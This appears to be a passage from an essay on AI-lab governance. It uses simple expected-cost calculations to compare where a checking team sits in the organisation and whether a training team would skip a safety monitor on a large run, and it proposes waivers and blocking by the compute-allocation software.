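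**The checking team works under the head of research.** Its members sit near the training engineers and hear about most things, so they find the gap nine times in ten (d = 0.9). They nearly always tell the head of research (r = 0.9), who is also responsible for the launch date and supports them only one time in five (q = 0.2). The training team can therefore expect to lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 days by taking the shortcut. That is less than six, so it leaves the monitor off.

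The checking team could appeal to the chief executive, but it would have to bypass the head of research, who sets its pay. If the head of research also writes the summary for the board committee, the committee might not learn of the exemption unless the external auditor happens to sample the run.

**The checking team works under the board committee.** The committee hires its leader and sets its budget. Engineers now tell the team less, so it finds the gap only six times in ten (d = 0.6). It is just as willing to report (r = 0.9), and the committee, which has no launch date to meet, backs it seven times in ten (q = 0.7). The expected loss rises to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 20 = 7.6 days, so the training team runs the monitor.

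| | Under the head of research | Under the board committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the gap | The checking team, quickly, through colleagues | The checking team, if it can read the chip records |
| Who can refuse the exemption | The head of research | The committee, on the team's advice |
| Who hears the appeal | The chief executive, if the checkers bypass their boss | The full board, if the chief executive objects |
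| Expected cost of the shortcut | 3.2 days | 7.6 days |
| Result | The monitor stays off | The monitor runs |

The better result depends on the checking team's access to information. If the engineers become so guarded that the team finds only four gaps in ten, the training team can expect to lose only 5 days by skipping the monitor, so it skips it again. With these numbers, d has to stay above about 0.48 for the training team to keep running the monitor. A committee that takes over the checking team should also give it a standing right to read the chip records, so that it doesn't depend on what engineers choose to mention.

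The committee could also act too late. If it meets every three months, a 30-day training run can start and finish between two meetings, and the model may already be on sale by the next one. Making the training team repeat the run would then punish the team without protecting anyone.

The company can avoid this by having the software that allocates chips block any large run that has neither a working monitor nor a signed waiver. The training team would then have to appeal, and the committee's chair could rule within two days. A missing monitor would stop a run by default, as missing evidence does in SUBSAFE.

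A strict committee can also be wrong. If the run was a harmless repeat, the monitor delayed the company by six days for nothing. The committee may refuse too many exemptions, as any overseer may when it gets more blame for accidents than for delays. Written waivers with an expiry date would help, as long as someone counts them. Ten waivers in a quarter would mean either that the rule is badly written or that the checkers are giving in, and the committee should find out which.

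Many companies will probably choose an arrangement between these two, such as putting the checking team under a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and also briefs the committee. This would fit the EU code if the officer doesn't also run research or products. Suppose the team then finds three-quarters of the gaps, is as willing to report them as before, and gets support half the time. The training team can expect to lose 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 6.75 days by taking the shortcut. That is less than a day more than it would lose by turning the monitor on, so it turns the monitor on.
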